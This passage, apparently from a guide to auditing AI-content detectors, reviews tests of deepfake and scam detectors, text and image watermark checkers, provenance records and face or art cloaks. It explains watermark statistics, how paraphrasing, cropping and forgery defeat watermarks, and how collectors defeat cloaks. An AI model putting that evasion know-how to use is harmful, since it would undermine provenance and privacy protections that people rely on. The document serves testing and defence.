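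Tests of how file quality affects a detector can miss the effect if the files are already degraded. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, compressed, blurred, recoloured, brightened and rotated images and videos taken from social media. For most of the academic and government detectors they tested, the AUC changed by less than a tenth. They suggest that the platforms had already compressed and blurred the files, so doing it again made little difference. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors in a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub.

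Six conditions, each present or absent, give 64 combinations, and few auditors have the resources to test them all. A sensible compromise would be to run the detector once on the original clips, once under each condition, and once with all the changes a forwarded clip typically goes through. The combined run matters because a detector may work on clips that have been either compressed or trimmed but fail on clips that have been both.

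### Six free tools and a trained eye

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six free tools on 250 still images. Two professional investigators with law-enforcement experience did the testing. Three of the tools are forensic tools that draw maps of noise and compression for a person to interpret. The other three are AI classifiers, which return a verdict and a score.

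| Tool | Type | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 30% | 17% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 43% | 16% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 62% | 13% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 8% | 30% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 8% | 48% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 7% | 52% |
| One investigator, by eye | None | 7% | 6% |

The forensic tools raised too many false alarms, and the classifiers missed too many fakes. Resizing a photograph or saving it again can leave traces that look like tampering on a forensic map. The tool Forensically flagged the repeating pattern of a building as a copied part of the picture.

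The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups of tools were tested on different images. The forensic tools were tested on 100 images, and the genuine ones included edited photographs. The classifiers were tested on a separate set of 150. Nobody knows how often they would have flagged the edited photographs.

The classifiers' results also varied widely by generator. All three missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. DecopyAI caught all ten images from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. With only ten images per test, a tool that missed them all might still catch as many as a quarter of HeyGen images in the long run, though that would still be poor. An average across such different results means little because it depends on which generators are included. Without the HeyGen images, DecopyAI's miss rate would have been 46%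 instead of 52%.

Detection scores are easy to misread. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive show the estimated chance that an image is fake, while Bitmind shows a confidence level for its verdict, real or fake. A score of 95% therefore means "almost certainly fake" on DecopyAI but can mean "almost certainly real" on Bitmind. A consumer test should check whether ordinary users understand the scores they see.

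The investigator who judged the 150 images by eye was right 94% of the time, against 79% for the best classifier. This doesn't mean people at home should trust their eyes, because the result comes from one person with professional training who knew to look for fakes and could zoom in on eyes, mouths and skin. Someone at home may be watching a small moving picture while a caller who sounds like their son begs for money. Some of the fakes also came from generators several years old, and the flaws that gave them away may be rarer in newer fakes.

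Rettinger and colleagues found that when the investigator and a classifier agreed, their shared answer was right 97% of the time. The researchers recommend combining tools with expert judgement, which seems right for police work. But the investigator alone was right 94% of the time, so most of that 97% comes from the investigator's skill. An untrained person who agrees with DecopyAI that a video is genuine may be making the same mistake as the tool.

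### When calling everything fake beats the detectors

Lin and colleagues took 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Ten professional annotators labelled each item, and political deepfake researchers checked the doubtful ones against fact-checking sites. The team then ran the detectors without adjusting them, as an ordinary user would.

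The best of twelve academic detectors had an AUC of 74.8% on images, and the best on video reached 73.7%. Three detectors from a DARPA research programme were generally worse, and one of them missed more than 99% of the fake images. The DARPA detectors' developers had trained them on a narrow range of older generators and the programme had ended, so their scores mostly show how quickly an unmaintained detector goes out of date.

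The commercial tools did better on images. The table gives results for some of them. The number of genuine items wrongly flagged is calculated from the published accuracy and miss rates, which imply 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos, although the paper's text gives lower numbers.

| Method | Fakes missed | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: calling everything fake | 0% | 32 of 32 | 86.2% |
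| Images: Reality Defender | 5.5% | 4 of 32 | 93.5% |
| Images: AI or Not | 12.0% | 1 of 32 | 89.2% |
| Images: Hive Moderation | 18.5% | 1 of 32 | 83.6% |
| Images: Deepfake Detector | 58.5% | 0 of 32 | 49.6% |
| Videos: calling everything fake | 0% | 32 of 32 | 81.5% |
| Videos: AI or Not | 17.0% | 19 of 32 | 75.1% |
| Videos: Hive Moderation | 66.0% | 3 of 32 | 44.5% |

Calling everything fake is useless as a method, but it beats Hive on images and all the tools on video, because more than four items in five were fake. Accuracy is the wrong measure for such a collection. The two error rates show much more clearly that Hive misses fake videos and AI or Not flags genuine ones. (The paper describes Hive's problem as flagging genuine videos, but its figures imply the reverse.)

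Incode, the third video tool, had the highest accuracy of the three, at 77.3%. Its miss rate was 10.5% and its AUC was 44.7%. A detector with that miss rate would get the same AUC if it flagged every genuine video as fake. Incode designed the tool for identity checks, and it rejects files in which it finds no face or only a small one. Lin and colleagues scored it on the files it accepted. That is reasonable, but a tool can improve its score by rejecting difficult files, so a test report should also give the share of files each tool judged.

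The labels may have made the detectors look worse than they are. "Fake" included memes, cartoons and pictures edited with ordinary software, so a tool that correctly found no AI in a doctored photograph could be marked wrong. The choice of images may also have made chatbots look better than they are. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an AUC of 96.6%, but some of the fakes were well known, and the model may already have had information about them. It would have no such information about a fake that a scammer had just made to fool one family.

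A newer test with harder pictures led to similar conclusions. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems, five of them commercial, on 79 fake and 21 genuine images. The team hand-picked the images to be difficult, and 78 of the 100 were at most 256 pixels on the longer side. One open-source detector was 81% accurate because it flagged every fake, but it also flagged 19 of the 21 genuine photographs.

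To avoid rewarding such detectors, the team ranked systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *TP* is the number of fakes caught, *FN* fakes missed, *TN* genuine images passed and *FP* genuine images flagged,

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses or always gives the same answer. Hive caught 24 of the 79 fakes and flagged none of the 21 genuine photographs, so its MCC is (24 × 21) / √(24 × 79 × 21 × 76), or 0.29. Neural Defend had the highest MCC, 0.88. It caught 77 of the 78 fakes it judged but flagged 3 of the 21 genuine photographs. MCC is a fairer way to rank detectors than accuracy, but a buyer still needs to know how often a detector misses fakes and how often it flags genuine images.

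Hive missed 70% of the fakes in this test but 18.5% of those in the political collection, and the most likely reason is the choice of images. Its AUC in this test was 90%, so its threshold was too high for these pictures, and Hive might have caught many more fakes with a lower one. The hardest fakes to detect were real photographs in which a phone's AI editor had changed one small area, because a score for the whole picture mostly reflects the part that is real.

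Deshmukh and colleagues call their collection a stress test and warn against treating its results as a measure of accuracy in everyday use. It has only 21 genuine images, so a tool that raised no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag up to 13% of genuine images in general.

### Scoring "uncertain"

Many of these tools can return an inconclusive result, and the tester has to decide how to score it. Suppose a detector labels 60 of 100 fake videos "fake", 25 "uncertain" and 15 "genuine". Of 100 genuine videos, it labels 3 "fake", 17 "uncertain" and 80 "genuine".

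| How the tester counts "uncertain" | Fakes missed | Genuine videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As a warning | 15% | 20% |
| As a pass | 40% | 3% |
| As an error on either kind of video | 40% | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 20% | 3.6% |

The last rule makes a detector look best, because it drops 42 of the 200 videos, probably the hardest ones. Deshmukh and colleagues used it but also published each system's coverage, the share of images on which it gave a verdict. The rule is fair as long as coverage appears next to the error rates, but an advertisement would probably leave coverage out.

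*Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* ran ten confirmed deepfakes and ten genuine viral videos through two public platforms. The measured catch rate varied widely depending on how the researchers counted an intermediate "Suspicious" label. With only ten fakes, each verdict on a fake moved the rate by ten percentage points.

The safest course is to publish all six counts, as in the example, and let readers apply their own rule. If the tester needs a headline figure, they should base the rule on what a user would do, so a scam test should count "this may be a scam" as a warning. It must then count the same words as a false alarm when they appear on genuine messages. AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) tell testers to write down their rule for ambiguous warnings and apply it equally to every product.

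Testers should report rejected files and frozen apps separately from "uncertain" results, because these failures give the user no help at all.

### What McAfee's 96% and 99% cover

When McAfee (2025) announced Scam Detector in May 2025, it said the tool "identifies AI-generated videos with 96% accuracy in seconds". But McAfee says elsewhere that the tool checks only a video's soundtrack and needs at least six seconds of it. A McAfee-sponsored article on TechRadar applies the 96% figure to videos with AI-manipulated audio, a narrower claim that is probably closer to what the company measured.

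The tool doesn't examine face swaps that keep the original voice, silent clips or five-second clips. If the app shows no warning on such a clip, a user could easily conclude that the video is genuine. The political deepfake study offers no evidence on audio detection, because Lin and colleagues assessed only the visuals and excluded genuine footage with fake audio.

In its announcement, McAfee doesn't say how many videos it tested, which voice generators made the fakes, how many genuine videos it included or what the two error rates were. AV-Comparatives has reviewed the product, but McAfee commissioned that review. Suppose 96% means that the tool catches 96% of fake voices and wrongly flags 4% of genuine ones. Out of 1,000 videos, of which 10 have a fake voice, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 40, so four in five warnings would be wrong. If the 4% consists mostly of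 missed fakes, the tool could be much more useful, but buyers can't tell from the published figure.

The tool flags about 1.5% of all text messages, so its false positive rate can't be much higher than that, even if every flag is wrong. But a much lower rate could still be a problem. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine texts, a third of its warnings would be false, yet it could still truthfully claim accuracy above 99% as long as it missed very few scams.

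The announcement also cites McAfee's research that Americans face an average of 14 scams a day. If those all came by text or email and the tool caught every one, its flag rates of 1.5% and 1.8% would mean that the average person received about 800 to 900 messages a day. That seems high, so an auditor would want to know whether most of the scams arrive by other routes, the research used a looser definition of a scam, or the tool misses a great many.

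A fair test of the 96% figure would use about 600 videos with cloned voices from several current generators, and at least as many genuine videos. With 600 cloned-voice videos, the measured catch rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The test would include clips just over and just under six seconds, speech with music behind it, and all four combinations of real or fake voice with real or fake picture. For text messages, the report should give results for Balanced, the default sensitivity, and ideally for High and Low too. The 99% figure applies to the text model in the initial release, so it needs retesting after every major update.

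### Genuine messages from banks and couriers

Scammers imitate banks and delivery companies, so genuine messages from those senders are the ones a scam detector is most likely to mistake for fraud. A real fraud alert is urgent, mentions money and may ask the customer to call a number. KSL found one such mistake in its small test, involving an Amazon order confirmation. Mistaking a genuine message for fraud can also cause harm. In McAfee's own announcement, the actor promoting Scam Detector recalls ignoring a genuine bill because he thought it was fake.

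An overall false positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose testers send a detector 10,000 genuine texts, of which 9,500 are chat between friends and 500 come from banks and couriers. The detector flags 25 of the bank and courier texts and none of the chat. Its overall false positive rate is only 0.25%, but it has flagged one in twenty of the messages that people most need to trust. Testers should report the rate for this group separately, and they should match every scam that imitates a courier with a genuine message from the same courier.

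AMTSO's guidelines require some testing for false alarms and recommend counting them towards the score. They suggest that testers visit genuine banking and shopping sites and send legitimate emails and messages. Staff of McAfee, F-Secure and Gen Digital, which owns Norton, helped to write the guidelines, so those vendors would have weak grounds for objecting to such a test.

Testers can easily collect messages they know are genuine by opening bank accounts, ordering parcels and making appointments, then keeping everything the companies send. The guidelines propose setting up realistic online identities to attract scammers, and the same identities could also receive the genuine messages. As with essays, a detector that flagged none of about 600 genuine messages would support a claim that its false-positive rate is below 0.5%.

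Scam samples need more care, because scam websites often disappear within days. A product that doesn't block a dead link has not failed, so testers must check that every link still works. Public lists of scam sites are convenient, but vendors use them too. If testers build an imitation scam, its web address will have no history, so products that rely on an address's reputation may respond differently than they would to a real scam. A good test uses both fresh real scams and imitations, and reports the results for each separately.

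A test should also include types of scam newer than the product. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) found that large language models handled unfamiliar scams better than models specially trained on known ones. A product that outperforms others on last year's scams could therefore do worse than them on next year's.

### The six-vendor comparison

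Artifact Security's evaluation of scam protection from McAfee and five other vendors should answer many of these questions. The laboratory planned to issue its final report on 16 March 2026. AMTSO's website at one time listed the publication date as 6 May and now lists it as 22 July. The entry names the vendors but includes no scores, and no results appear to be public as of early December. Retests or disputes could explain the delay, but buyers still have no independent comparison of the six.

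When scores appear, readers should check what each one covers. Artifact Security may combine several products from one vendor, such as Norton 360 with the Genie scam checker. That is a sensible way to measure the most protection a customer can buy, but readers would learn little about Genie by itself, which is what KSL's reporters tried. The plan also limits malicious scenarios to those with clear malicious intent. This avoids arguments over how to label them, but could leave out the borderline messages that people most want help with, such as an offer from a shop that might be dishonest or just badly run.

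## Testing watermark and provenance checkers

Deepfake detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident, and those traces can change with every new model. A watermark is a trace added deliberately, so a positive result from a matching checker can be much more reliable. But the checker can't recognise content from a generator that adds no watermark or uses a different key.

### How a checker finds a watermark

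John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the simplest text watermarks in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing from several likely candidates. Before each choice, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary randomly in half, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one half. The favoured half changes from token to token, so readers don't notice a pattern. A checker with the key recreates every split and counts the tokens from the favoured halves.

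Someone writing without the key would use favoured words about half the time. If *g* is the number of favoured words among *T* words, the checker calculates

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

The top of the formula is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance variation. A text with 128 favoured words out of 200 has a surplus of 28, so *z* is 28/√50, or about 3.96. Chance produces a score that high roughly 4 times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer's team considered a threshold of *z* > 4, which this text would reach with one more favoured word. The formula is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it gives more false positives than expected, so testers should also count false positives on real human writing.

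Editing weakens a text watermark quickly, because changing one word also changes the splits for the words that follow. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate that if someone replaces a share *δ* of the words at random, and each split depends on the *h* words before it, a share (1 − *δ*)^(*h*+1) of the signal survives. With *h* = 4, replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the signal. The surplus of 28 would fall to about 17 and *z* to 2.3, a score that occurs by chance in about one in 100 texts. The checker would need about 570 words, instead of 200, to reach the original score.

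AI companies now use other schemes. For each token, Google's SynthID-Text has the model draw several candidates, which then compete in a small tournament. The key gives the candidates random-looking scores, and the higher score wins. Claude models use a version of this method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU with its own method, textGrain, in which the key selects one of several adjusted sets of word probabilities that average out to the model's original probabilities. The checkers for both methods still look for a pattern that would rarely arise by chance.

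These methods work only when the model has a choice of words. In a tournament with one round and two possible scores, a marked token has the higher score with probability 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the chance that two draws from the model give the same token. If two words are equally likely, *C* is 1/2 and the probability is 62.5%. If only one word fits, *C* is 1 and the probability is 50%, the same as in unmarked text. Short answers, factual passages and proofread essays therefore carry little or no signal. In OpenAI's own test, with a false positive rate of 1%, the textGrain checker detected 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian. OpenAI says it can strengthen the mark in languages where detection is weak.

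*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its image watermark, describes a pair of neural networks. The first makes tiny changes to a picture, and the second learns to recognise them, even after everyday edits. The second produces a score, and the developers set the threshold after training to get the false positive rate they want.

### What a signed record proves

Content Credentials are provenance records defined by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. When a camera or editing program saves a file, it records what it did, along with a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. A checker computes the code again and verifies the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the file without updating the record, the codes won't match. Anyone can run this check because the public key can't be used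 to create signatures and is therefore safe to share.

A valid provenance record shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the content is true. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign one of a staged accident or of a deepfake playing on a screen.

The record is also easy to lose. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 AI-made pictures posted on X, and none still had Content Credentials, because X removes such data on upload. Taking a screenshot also removes it. OpenAI puts both a record and a watermark in its pictures because the record holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive.

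Checkers can also reject genuine provenance records. Google lists several harmless reasons why Gemini may label Content Credentials invalid, including an older version of the format and a bug in the app that made the file. Users could easily take "invalid" to mean "fake", so an audit should include unaltered files from older cameras and apps.

### Which generators a checker covers

An audit of a watermark checker has to measure which generators the checker covers, how often the watermark survives ordinary sharing, and how often attempts to remove it or forge it onto genuine content succeed.

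Google's checkers don't all cover the same generators. On 6 October 2026 the company opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* adds that Apple will join soon. But the checker in the Gemini app recognises only Google's content, according to the app's help page. A picture from ChatGPT could therefore test positive on the website and negative in the app, so a test report has to name the checker as well as the watermark.

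In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although new laws in California and the EU had just begun to require them. Among the rest, only one company's detector identified all the test images made with its own AI.

Coverage also depends on when the generator made the file. Ali's 200 pictures came from the week after OpenAI launched its GPT-Image-2 generator in April 2026. OpenAI's checker found SynthID in 18% of them overall, but in none of the 145 posted before 25 April and in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI had evidently begun adding the watermark almost a month before announcing it.

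Hive's detector, which looks for general signs of AI, caught 168 of the same 200 pictures. Neither tool flagged any of 200 genuine photographs from 2014 or earlier, so a false positive rate above about 1.5% is unlikely for either. An ordinary detector may be much more useful than a watermark checker for pictures from a generator that has just adopted a watermark.

### Whether the mark survives ordinary sharing

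Ali's figure of 36 out of 55 is a poor estimate of how often the watermark survives, because some of the pictures may date from before OpenAI turned the watermark on, and Ali could not verify which generator had made them. It's better to start with new files, confirm that the checker finds the watermark in each, and then share or edit them.

Reuters tested Meta's checker this way in July 2026, as GDN Online reported. The checker recognised all 40 original images from Meta's Muse Image generator but missed 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their size. Meta says on its website that the checker can identify its images even after cropping. The company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might remove the signal, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Cropping to a third of the picture is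 heavy, but people do it when they cut one face out of a group photo.

Google's figures for SynthID are much better. Rijo reports that the company's researchers measured a catch rate of 99.72% across worst-case alterations, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method caught 83.37%. They tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, so the result may not apply to the public website.

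There is little independent evidence on how well SynthID survives sharing. In a survey of public checkers, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Google's checker missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. In a small test for eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, Gemini recognised a cropped Google image. Such anecdotes help identify conditions to test, but they are almost no use for estimating how often the watermark survives. With about 600 new images, a tester could measure the survival rate to within four percentage points for each condition, such as a messaging app, a screenshot, a crop or a photograph of a screen.

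Text watermarks do much worse than image watermarks when someone rewrites the content. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three methods on paraphrased text, including Kirchenbauer's and an open-source configuration of SynthID. Paraphrasing removed Kirchenbauer's watermark from every text in which the checker had found it. The SynthID configuration detected only 59 marked texts (20%) before paraphrasing, and 58 of those lost the mark afterward. It also had a false positive rate of 5.4%.

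Google's checker uses a different configuration, and the settings probably matter a great deal. The paper cites another study in which SynthID still caught about 50% of texts after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. Even those rates would be too low for a teacher to rely on, since a student can paraphrase an essay for free.

### Removal and forgery

A determined opponent can probably remove any current watermark. Delbianco and colleagues cite a proof that no watermark can withstand every efficient attacker who can make small changes and check that the quality is still good. *SynthID-Image* sets the more modest goal of resisting attackers with limited information and computing power. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, and the watermark withstood a basic attack but not more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise removal rate.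 An audit should also report picture quality after each attack, because an attack that ruins the picture is much less of a threat.

Forgery could do more harm than removal, because it can make a genuine photograph look AI-made. In *Reject and Report* (2026), a checker for a research watermark accepted 95.6% of one kind of forgery and 99.0% of another when the forger used the same image model as the original generator. When the forger used a different model, it accepted 75.1% of the first kind. A new defence cut acceptance of the first kind from 95.6% to 1.4% and raised an alert on 94.3% of those forgeries. The paper did not test Google's SynthID, so it shows that forgery is a serious risk for some watermarks but not how easily someone could forge SynthID.

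Genuine content can also carry an AI watermark. Suppose someone uses Google's AI to remove a lamp post from a real photograph of a protest. The checker may correctly find SynthID, and a politician could then dismiss the whole photograph as fake. Google therefore says that a positive result means its AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. In Google's video example, Gemini finds the watermark in ten seconds of the audio but not in the visuals.

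OpenAI has made its wording more cautious. An earlier help page stated that if the checker found a signal, OpenAI's tools had generated the image. The current page says only that the tools "likely processed" the image, and that the signal doesn't show how much they contributed. An audit should include genuine photographs with small AI edits and test whether users understand the result.

### When the chatbot gets the answer wrong

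A checker can give a wrong answer even when the watermark works. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored Photo* (2026) describes a test from January 2026, when reporters asked Gemini whether Google's AI had altered a photograph, posted by the White House, of an activist crying during her arrest. Gemini first said that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. Its second answer called the picture authentic and did not mention SynthID. Its third cited SynthID and concluded that Google's AI had not made the picture. An earlier post of the same scene showed the woman composed, so the picture was doctored, but the reporters had no other way to check for the watermark and couldn't tell which answer about Google's AI was right.

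Six months later, the fact-checker Maarten Schenk found a more systematic fault in Gemini. When someone checked several files in one chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first file (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). It labelled a genuine photograph as AI-made if the user had uploaded a Google AI picture before it, and the reverse also happened. Google had fixed the fault by 16 July 2026, and Schenk's own tests appeared to confirm this.

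Such faults are more likely when a chatbot reports the result, because it can mix the watermark check with other information. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for SynthID and also uses "its own reasoning". That may help users, but it makes the watermark hard to test. *MarkNull* relied on Gemini because Google doesn't publish its detection code, so some of the paper's results could reflect the chatbot's mistakes. A tester should open a new chat for every file, repeat some of the checks, and compare the answers with those from the SynthID Detector website, which reports only on the watermark.

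### What "not detected" means

A checker may find no watermark in a file because a person made it, because it came from a generator the checker doesn't cover, because the generator's owner hadn't yet adopted watermarks, or because editing removed the mark. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-made. Half of those 300 come from generators the checker covers, and the watermark has survived in 80% of these. The checker finds 120 watermarks and reports "not detected" for the other 880 pictures, but 180 of those, or about 20%, are AI-made. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 30% to about 20%, which is useful but far from proof that a person made it.

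Checkers explain this result with varying degrees of care.

| Checker | What the company says a negative result means | Is that accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector website | The checker found no confident signal, which doesn't entirely rule out AI | Yes |
| Gemini app | Google's AI didn't create or edit the file, but another company's AI may have | No. The same help page admits that the mark may be undetectable after many alterations |
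| OpenAI's website | The checker found no OpenAI signal, but OpenAI's tools may still have processed the file | Yes. The page also lists the likely reasons |
| Anthropic's checker for Claude's text | The check can't confirm that a person wrote the text | Yes |

Gemini's wording is the most worrying, because many people will probably use the app and few will read the rest of the help page. Someone who heavily crops a picture made with Google AI could get what looks like Google's assurance that its AI wasn't involved.

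For text, Delbianco and colleagues propose three possible results: "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive". The provider would set separate limits on how often the checker wrongly reports a watermark and how often it wrongly rules one out. If the checker couldn't give either answer within those limits, it would call the result inconclusive. In their simulation, passages of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm answer after ordinary editing. This is better than a plain yes or no, but a hurried reader could still take "not supported" to mean that a person wrote the text. A consumer checker should state next to that result that the text may still be AI-generated.

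A positive result is much stronger evidence, but Google says its checker can, very rarely, find a watermark in a file that never had one. Google says people make about a million checks a day. If all those files were unmarked, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 files wrongly flagged each day. Ali found that requiring at least two checkers to agree reduces this kind of error. Of the 200 genuine photographs, 56 were flagged by at least one of five checkers, including OpenAI's, but only four were flagged by two or more. Requiring two to agree still caught 183 of the 200 AI pictures.

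### Open and closed checkers

Anyone can use Google's and OpenAI's image checkers, but usage limits restrict tests on thousands of files. Gemini allows roughly 10 image checks a day, so testing 600 pictures in a single condition would take one account about two months. The SynthID Detector website also has daily limits, and its terms ban automated bulk checks. OpenAI now has an interface for developers, with higher limits for approved public-interest work such as fact-checking and research.

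Access to text checkers is much more restricted. Anthropic limits its checker to selected users, and OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content permits such limits for now, because unreliable results could mislead people. A teacher therefore can't check an essay for either company's watermark without special access.

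Outsiders without a watermark's key can learn little about it. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find out whether Claude Fable had a text watermark, as Anthropic stated. The published test has a model copy a number and then choose one of four words. If the watermark depends on the preceding text, different numbers should push the model towards different words. The test worked on a small open model but found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations on Fable. Experiments on the open model showed one possible reason. If the watermarking program treats a number in the user's request as text it has already marked, it doesn't mark the word after the copied number, which is the word the test measures.

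A redesigned test found a clear shift on Fable and none on two other Claude models that Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic listed the other two models as watermarked, one of them then showed a similar shift without any refusals, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. Still, an open model without a watermark had produced a shift as large as Fable's. The redesigned test collected more than 13,000 responses, while someone with the watermark key could probably have settled the question with a few long passages.

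Closed checkers make attacks harder. Unlimited queries would help people evade watermark detection, as they would with text detectors. They would also help forgers, who could keep adjusting a picture until the checker accepted it. *SynthID-Image* lists query limits as one defence. A few hundred free checks help an attacker more than an auditor, because the attacker may need to fool the checker only once.

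A better watermark might reduce this conflict. *PP-Mark* (2026) describes an image watermark that anyone can verify. In one test, forgers tried to transfer the marks of two older methods onto 100 other pictures. PP-Mark's checker accepted less than 1% of the results, no more than its normal rate of false positives. That is promising, but it doesn't show how hard it is to copy PP-Mark's own watermark.

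Until such methods are proven, companies have good reason to keep their keys secret, but auditors can still test the checkers. Companies can publish the method without publishing the key, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. Companies could also let auditors they don't choose run thousands of files through a named version of the checker and publish the error rates.

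## Testing cloaking tools for images, faces and voices

A cloak is harder to make work than a watermark, which only has to remain detectable after editing. The cloak must keep misleading AI systems that its maker has never seen, run by people who may be trying to remove it. Outside researchers have defeated the best-known cloaks for faces and art, often with ordinary software. Glaze's developers reply that an imperfect cloak still helps artists. To settle that disagreement, testers have to measure how much effort it took to break a cloak and how much protection was left, as well as whether it can be broken.

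### What a cloak changes

A face recognition system converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats pictures with similar embeddings as showing the same person. Many image generators also convert pictures into numbers before learning from them, and those numbers reflect style as well as content. If *g*(*x*) is the embedding of a picture *x*, a cloaking tool searches for a change *δ* that is too small for people to notice but moves *g*(*x* + *δ*) far from *g*(*x*).

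Imagine a face recognition system that represents each photograph with only two numbers. Anna's ordinary photographs land near (1, 1), but she posts only cloaked ones, which land near (9, 2). A stranger's photographs land at (2, 1). An uncloaked security camera picture of Anna then lands at (1.2, 1). This is 0.8 away from the stranger's photographs and about 7.9 away from Anna's cloaked ones, so the system identifies her as the stranger. But if a friend posts one uncloaked photograph of Anna that lands at (1, 1), it is only 0.2 away from the camera picture, and the system identifies her correctly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture could greatly reduce the protection that real tools provide.

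The maker of a cloaking tool doesn't have the opponent's model, so the tool computes its changes against models the maker does have. The maker hopes that other models will respond the same way.

| Aim | Tools | Opponent | What a tester should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a face | Fawkes, LowKey | Someone who matches new photographs with pictures from the web | How often the system fails to name the user from a new, uncloaked photograph |
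| Preventing imitation of a style | Glaze, Mist | Someone who trains an image generator on one artist's work | Whether people find the imitations worse than those based on uncloaked art |
| Spoiling training data | Nightshade | A company that collects pictures in bulk | Whether the trained model draws the wrong things, and whether the company can filter out the cloaked pictures |
| Preventing voice cloning | AntiFake | Someone who clones a voice from a recording | Whether the clone passes for the speaker |

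*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a change to an artist's images called a "style cloak". The cloak protects an individual artist against fine-tuning, which means giving an existing image generator extra training on that artist's pictures. The tool has little or no effect on styles that generators have already learned, such as Van Gogh's, according to its website.

Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago team, is meant to damage models that train on the pictures it alters. According to the makers' description in NSCAD Library's *Nightshade App*, a model trained on enough of these pictures might respond to a request for a cow in space with a handbag in space. Earlier attacks of this kind typically needed bad samples to make up nearly 20% of the training set, or nearly 200 million pictures in a set of a billion. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out that even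 a huge set usually contains only thousands of pictures of any one concept. If a set had 5,000 cow pictures, a fifth of them would be 1,000, which a group of artists could supply.

### An opponent who can wait

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that face cloaks can't give lasting privacy, because the user commits to a cloak first and the collector can respond for years. They tested this on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they cloaked every picture of one celebrity that the collector would find, then checked whether the system could identify that person from new photographs. WebFace, an older model, failed to identify people in 8% of photographs when they hadn't used a cloak and in 55% to 77% when they had.

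Against other models, the results depended on the tool.

| Face recognition model | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Celeb1M | Failed | Worked (100% errors) | Worked |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| A model the researchers adapted from OpenAI's CLIP (January 2021) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

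MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the collector only had to choose a different model rather than wait for a later one. That is even worse for users, but it is weak evidence about the effect of time. The team's better evidence comes from ordinary object recognition, where changes computed against the best models of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

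Collectors who know which tool people use don't need to wait. The team trained a model to resist Fawkes and LowKey using only the tools' public versions, and the model recognised cloaked users as reliably as everyone else. A cloak with a secret random element for each user might prevent this, but nobody had worked out how to design one, and it could still fail against later models.

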